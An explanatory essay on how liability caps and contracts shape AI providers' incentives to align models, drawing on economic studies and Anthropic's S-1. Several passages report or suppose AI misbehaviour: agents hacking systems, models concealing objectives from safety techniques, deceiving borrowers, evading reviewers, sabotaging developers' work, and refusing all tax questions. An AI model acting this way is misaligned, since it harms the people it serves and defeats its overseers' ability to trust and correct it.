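Each extra dollar a provider spends on alignment usually prevents less harm than the one before, because the provider fixes the easiest problems first. A provider that bears only part of the harm therefore stops spending too early. If it bears 10% of the harm, it stops when another dollar would still prevent $10 of harm.

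Suppose a fix costs $50 million and saves 1,000 deployers $100,000 each in expected losses, or $100 million in total. The fix is worth making overall, but a provider that bears 10% of the losses saves only $10 million, so it would lose $40 million by making it. The provider would have to bear at least half of the losses to break even.

The size of the shortfall depends on how quickly the returns on safety spending diminish. Suppose, for example, that expected losses, in millions of dollars, equal 10,000 divided by what the provider spends.

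| Provider's share of losses | Provider spends | Expected losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100m | $100m | $200m |
| 10% | $32m | $316m | $348m |
| 1% | $10m | $1,000m | $1,010m |

In the earlier example of a $25 million failure, the provider's share was between zero and 8%. The table leaves out every other reason a provider has to make its model safe, so it shows the effect of liability alone.

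A liability cap also gives the provider no reason to limit a failure once losses have passed the cap. Suppose the provider could build an alarm that lets banks switch off a faulty assistant within a day, reducing one bank's loss from $25 million to $5 million. Under a $2 million cap, the provider would pay $2 million with or without the alarm.

Economists have studied the same problem in companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explained that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. They will take too little care and may engage in activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. His example is a power company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. A contractual cap on liability puts even a rich provider in a similar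 position, because it can treat a $25 million failure at one bank as a $2 million failure.

### Whether customers pay for safety through the price

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain easily will reach an efficient outcome no matter which of them is legally liable. On this reasoning, the provider should make the $50 million fix and charge for it. Each deployer bears 90% of its losses, so the fix is worth $90,000 to it. If the provider raises its price by $60,000, it collects $60 million, saves $10 million in liability and spends $50 million, so it gains $20 million. Each deployer gains $30,000.

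Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, proved a formal version of this result for products such as guns and cars, where both the maker and the user can reduce the danger to other people. They showed that holding only users liable is efficient if users can pay for all the harm they cause, can see how safe a product is before buying it, and buy in a competitive market. Users then take care themselves and also demand safe products. A large bank can pay for a $25 million failure, so the result supports leaving liability with the bank if the other conditions hold.

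Smaller companies in the chain may not be able to pay the damages they owe. Suppose an integrator with $1 million of assets sells a summary tool that injures a patient, and it owes the patient $3 million. The integrator will not pay extra for a safer model to avoid the $2 million it cannot pay. For such cases, Hay and Spier generally favour making the user pay first and the maker cover the shortfall. The EU's product liability rules have a similar effect for physical injuries.

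Hay and Spier found an important exception. Making the maker liable raises the price for everyone, and if dangerous users care less about price than safe users do, the safe users leave first. A provider that charged every customer for the average risk might lose the offices that use its model to summarise meetings and keep the hospitals. But unlike most gun makers, a provider often knows who its customers are and what they do, so it can avoid much of this by charging hospitals more.

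The weak bargaining power that banks often complain about is a smaller obstacle to the fix than it seems, because a dominant provider also wants the extra $60 million. Its power mainly lets it keep more of the gain. Coordination is a harder problem, because no single bank will pay $50 million for a fix that is worth $90,000 to it and that 999 others would then get for free. The provider has to raise the price for everyone or sell the safer model as a separate product, which it will do only if it expects enough customers to choose the safer model.

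Deployers also won't pay to prevent harms that never cost them anything. Suppose the fix costs $120 million. It would save the provider and its deployers $100 million, and save another $100 million for people who never complain or have no legal claim. The fix is worth $200 million in total, but the companies would pay at most $100 million for it. A borrower misled by an AI agent may never find out, and so may never ask the bank for the money back. Bank supervisors reduce this problem by ordering banks to compensate customers, including those who did not complain.

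Some victims have no connection to the deployer. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Reuters cited cases in which OpenAI's agents hacked an AI start-up and breached an Australian health data portal. People whose records leak from a portal like that take no part in negotiating the price of a safer model.

### What buyers can see

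Customers can already compare how often models make things up. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

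These differences are large, and a bank can learn about them without the providers' help. This supports the Coasean argument, since a bank that wants a model that responds "I don't know" when it lacks an answer can find one and pay for it. Providers also have a reason to improve a figure that rivals can use in advertising against them.

But this "hallucination rate", as Artificial Analysis calls it, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that knows 95% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest would give about three wrong answers per 100 questions, while one that knows 60% and guesses on only 11% of the rest would give more than four. The tested models also ran at different effort settings. And a general test does not measure how often a bank's own assistant will misstate a deadline once the bank has added its own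 instructions and documents.

It is also unclear whether customers pay for lower rates of guessing. Companies keep buying models that often guess, presumably because they care more about what else the models can do. Measuring how much they value honesty would require comparing the prices and sales of otherwise similar models, and no such study seems to exist.

Alignment failures are much harder to observe than factual errors. A tester can look up the answer to a factual question, but a model's willingness to mislead borrowers may appear only under particular conditions, such as when an agent is about to miss a repayment target. Borrowers who are successfully misled don't complain, so the bank sees only that repayments have risen and might conclude that the model is unusually good.

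Providers have trouble measuring alignment too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company warned that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result". Customers cannot sensibly pay more for alignment that the provider is struggling to measure, and a provider that had achieved it would find it hard to prove.

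The Coasean reply is therefore fairly convincing for frequent, visible errors at a solvent bank, but weak for rare or concealed failures, where the provider's low share of the losses matters most.

### When both sides can prevent a failure

Simply increasing the provider's share would weaken the deployer's incentive to spend on its own checks, because the deployer bears only the remaining share, 1 − s. It spends on checks until (1 − s)·H·(−∂p/∂y) = 1.

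Suppose a bank can pay staff $40,000 a year to check its assistant's riskiest answers, and the checks prevent $100,000 of expected losses. If the provider bears 10% of the losses, the checks save the bank $90,000 in losses, so it keeps paying for them. If the provider bears 90%, they save the bank only $10,000, so it has a financial reason to stop, even though the checks prevent more in total losses than they cost.

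Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this problem in teams that share their joint earnings. If nobody can observe how hard each member works, no way of dividing the full earnings gives everyone a reason to make the efficient effort. Border (2004), in a set of lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why. When output falls, nobody knows who slacked, so everyone's pay must fall by enough to deter each of them. But those cuts would add up to more than the drop in output.

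The same arithmetic applies to an AI failure. For the bank and the provider each to have the full incentive to prevent a $25 million loss, each must lose $25 million when it happens. Together they would lose $50 million, twice the loss they have to divide. Holmstrom's solution is to let an outsider run a scheme in which the two parties' payments don't have to add up to the loss. For example, the bank could pay its customers $25 million in compensation, and the provider could pay the government a $25 million fine.

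Such a fine would give the bank and the provider a strong joint reason to hide a failure, because revealing a $25 million failure would cost them $50 million between them. The fine would also require a regulator with power over the provider, but bank supervisors mostly fine banks, which already bear most of the loss.

Negligence rules offer another solution if a court can tell whether the provider took proper care. Shavell explains that a company that takes proper care avoids liability under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only reduces the chance of having to pay. Suppose a $50 million fix would cut the capped damages a provider expects to pay from $60 million to $30 million. Under strict liability, the provider would not make the fix because it costs more than the $30 million it saves. If courts treat the fix as the minimum standard of care, making it saves the full $60 million,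 so the provider would make it. The bank then bears any losses that still occur, which gives it a full incentive to run its own checks.

This depends on evidence that banks and courts usually lack. A court has to know which fixes were available, what they would have cost and whether the provider made them. Audit rights and test records could improve safety more than a higher liability cap would, because they allow a court or arbitrator to judge each side's care separately. The provider's incentive would still weaken if its standard contract capped its liability for negligence at a very small amount.

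A change in the law might also have little effect if contracts can reverse it. If a new statute made providers liable to banks' customers, a provider could use an indemnity to pass the cost back to each bank. The proposed AI LEAD Act in the US partly addresses this problem.

### Rules that bind only the deployer

When regulators cannot impose requirements on a provider, they often impose them on its customers instead. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that this can make the final product less safe.

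In the paper's simplest model, a provider first brings a product to some level of safety, and a specialist company, such as an integrator, then adds more. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for safer products, so the model sets revenue equal to the final level of safety. The two companies share that revenue. The table below applies the paper's formulas to an equal split.

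| Rule | Safety added by provider | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Final product must reach 0.4; only the specialist is bound | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the provider and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. A required minimum of 0.4 lowers safety even though the product already exceeds it, because the provider knows the specialist must reach 0.4 even without its help. The provider stops spending on safety, keeps half of the slightly lower revenue, and ends up better off. The specialist does all the safety work for a much smaller profit, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

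Laufer and colleagues proved that, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. The effect is larger when the provider takes a bigger share. It disappears if the minimum is at least as high as the safety the companies would have reached on their own. Suitable rules for both companies can improve safety and raise both companies' profits. Without rules, each would like the other to invest more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so.

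US bank guidance and Canada's Guideline E-23 resemble the rule that binds only the specialist, since they apply to institutions and not to model providers. It is unknown whether they are weak enough to backfire, because nobody can say how safe banks' AI systems would have been without them, and Laufer and colleagues did not test their model against data from real companies.

The result also depends on the specialist being able to replace the provider's safety work. A bank can often correct factual errors itself, for example by making its assistant take tax deadlines from an approved table, but it cannot easily remove a hidden tendency to deceive. If a rule effectively required banks to use only models without that tendency, the provider of an unsafe model would have to improve it or lose their business. A rule that required only documentation would not put this pressure on the provider, because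 the bank could write the documents without making the model any safer.

### When liability drives suppliers away

Deployers control much of what can go wrong, and a provider that had to pay for all their mistakes might raise its price or stop selling to the riskiest customers. Something similar happened to US medical implant makers in the 1990s.

Vitek was the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. Its implants began to break apart in patients, and it went bankrupt in June 1990, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from all of them. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40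 million.

DuPont had told implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that the makers had to rely on their own medical judgment, a disclaimer similar to those foundation model providers use today. The disclaimer did not prevent the lawsuits, and DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after patients also began suing over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer could afford to honour them.

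Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured how this affected innovation. They took US patents that companies applied for between 1985 and 1995 and compared implants with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting in other medical devices.

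Implant patenting might have fallen for other reasons, such as patients losing confidence in implants. Galasso and Luo also compared US companies with foreign ones, which faced similar changes in demand but could more easily buy polymers abroad. US implant patenting fell relative to foreign patenting, and device approvals fell too. The suppliers' own innovation in polymers did not fall noticeably, because implants were a tiny part of their business.

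In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protected suppliers of implant materials from liability if they had not helped design or produce the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four to five years later. Galasso and Luo describe this part of their analysis as illustrative, so the recovery is weaker evidence than the fall in patenting after 1990. They estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures.

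Galasso and Luo suggest that the same could happen in AI, where large suppliers serve many industries and many of their customers are small companies that might go bankrupt. In their theoretical model, a supplier can cover a moderate risk by charging more, but it stops selling to a market if the expected liability exceeds what customers there would pay. For instance, if serving a small clinic creates $50,000 a year of expected liability for the provider, but the clinic would pay at most $20,000 a year for the model, no price works for both.

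The comparison with polymers is less worrying for two reasons. First, DuPont could do little to make Vitek's implants safer (in the incentive model, −∂p/∂x was close to zero), so its liability added costs but almost no safety. A foundation model provider can prevent many failures through training and testing, so liability could make its models safer as well as more expensive. Second, if a use does more harm than good and nobody can make it safer, a provider is right to withdraw from it.

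Withdrawal would also cost a model provider more than it cost the polymer suppliers. One estimate put their sales to implant makers at 0.005% of their sales to other industries. By contrast, the research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that business customers account for 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Banks, insurers and hospitals are only some of those customers, but they are too valuable for a provider to drop as readily as DuPont dropped implant makers. A provider might still refuse particular uses, such as diagnosis.

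The implant case is also unusual. Two earlier studies, including one by Galasso and Luo, found that greater liability was on average associated with more research spending or more patents, partly because companies worked on safer products. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), also by Galasso and Luo, found that medical device companies launched fewer new products in categories affected by lawsuits, even if they were not sued themselves, but did not patent less.

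A version of the 1998 law for AI would be harder to write. It made sense to protect a company that sold plastic and had no part in designing the implant. But much of an AI product's behaviour comes from its foundation model, and some providers sell versions for healthcare or finance. A law that protected every provider as if it were a supplier of raw material would remove liability from the company best placed to prevent many failures.

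### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must disclose the risks it faces, and these disclosures can partly show how a provider sees its own liability. Anthropic filed its public registration statement (Form S-1) on 26 October 2026. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335. The same section in the filing by SpaceX, which also has an AI business, was 38 pages out of more than 250.

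Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what its agents do, according to Free Press Journal's account of a September Reuters report. The company also said it was unclear whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else. Agents can work for days with access to a customer's systems, and they could delete data or make payments that are difficult to reverse.

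If a provider expects some courts to set its caps aside, it expects to pay for more of the harm than the contract specifies, which would strengthen its incentive to prevent failures. But the risk-factor warning in the company's filing is weak evidence of what the company does. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from claims that it misled investors, so they include possibilities that may never affect a decision about training. One company's filing is also weak evidence of how its rivals think.

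Shavell's problem still applies to Anthropic's largest possible liabilities. Nolan quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Liability beyond what a provider and its insurers could pay gives the provider no extra reason to be careful. Liability is therefore better suited to preventing errors such as a wrong tax deadline than to preventing a catastrophe.

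Extra safety work can also cost a provider more than salaries and computing time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that added safety testing could affect its competitive position. A provider that delays a release by two months for testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. In the incentive model, this raises the cost of x, so the provider stops even earlier.

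### Other reasons to align a model

Even without liability, a provider would have reasons to align its models, including the risk that customers leave after a bad failure. In the earlier example, the provider was $40 million short of breaking even on the fix. Suppose each of its 1,000 customers pays $2 million a year and half of that is profit. The provider then breaks even if the fix keeps, for one more year, 40 customers who would otherwise have left. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year, so for a large provider the risk of losing customers could easily be a stronger incentive than capped liability.

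The risk of losing customers gives a provider reason to align its models only if customers can tell that the model caused the failure and that a rival's model would have been better. A bank may blame its integrator, or keep the failure quiet to protect its reputation. It may also have built so much around one model that switching would cost more than the failure did.

Reputation is also a weaker incentive because providers partly share it. Ortutay reports that Anthropic also warned investors about safety incidents involving other companies' models. If a failure at one company damages trust in all of them, a provider that spends money on preventing failures also protects its rivals. Each provider then has a reason to spend less than would be best for the industry.

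Providers' use of their own models may also be their strongest commercial reason to align them. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. It warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work and introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or the training of future models. When a model sabotages its own developer's work, the developer bears the whole loss, so s equals 1. The resulting fixes should help banks that use the model to write software, but they may not help with failures that appear only when an agent collects debts or summarises medical records.

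Direct lawsuits give providers a further reason to align their models. The families suing OpenAI over ChatGPT never agreed to a business contract with a liability cap. Banks and hospitals that rent OpenAI's models may also benefit if the company responds by training them differently, but probably won't if it instead adds filters and parental controls to the ChatGPT app.

Some providers also have duties beyond profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect a majority of the board. These arrangements could lead the company to spend more on alignment than its liability would justify. They could also have little effect when competition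 is intense, and outsiders have no good way to tell which has happened.

### Real alignment or fewer visible errors

A provider can be held liable only for failures that someone notices, traces to the model and proves. Greater liability would therefore give it a reason to prevent those failures first, even if others were more harmful.

Making a model less useful is sometimes the cheapest way to reduce provable failures. A provider worried about claims over tax deadlines could train its model to refuse all questions about tax. The model would then give no wrong deadlines, but 40,000 savers would have to find the answer elsewhere, and the model would be no better aligned. Adding a warning to every answer would be even cheaper.

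Factual errors are a fairly favourable case, because the visible measure is close to what customers want. A model that learns to say "I don't know" instead of guessing has improved. With deception, a model can score well on the measure without becoming honest. If a provider penalises its debt collection agent during training whenever a reviewer spots a misleading statement, the agent may learn to be honest, or it may learn to mislead people in ways that reviewers miss. Both would reduce lawsuits in the short term, and the provider might not know which it had achieved.

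Liability could reward real alignment more reliably if it depended partly on what the provider did before the failure. A court could ask whether the provider tested for deception in realistic conditions, investigated warning signs and told its customers what it found. A provider could not satisfy that standard just by making failures harder to spot. But it might avoid tests whose results could later count against it, unless the law required them.

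No study appears to have compared providers' spending on alignment under higher and lower liability, or checked whether customers who negotiate higher caps get safer models. Most of the contracts are confidential, and providers do not publish alignment budgets in a form that allows comparison. The case that the split weakens incentives therefore rests on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

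The EU's new product liability rules may soon make a better test possible, because they cover physical injuries but not purely financial losses. If liability changes what providers do, they should reduce errors that injure patients faster than errors that only cost people money. Researchers could test models released before and after the rules apply on both medical and financial tasks and compare the trends, much as Galasso and Luo compared implants with other devices. They would have to allow for providers often improving a model at many tasks at once, and they would need to test the older models while those are still available.
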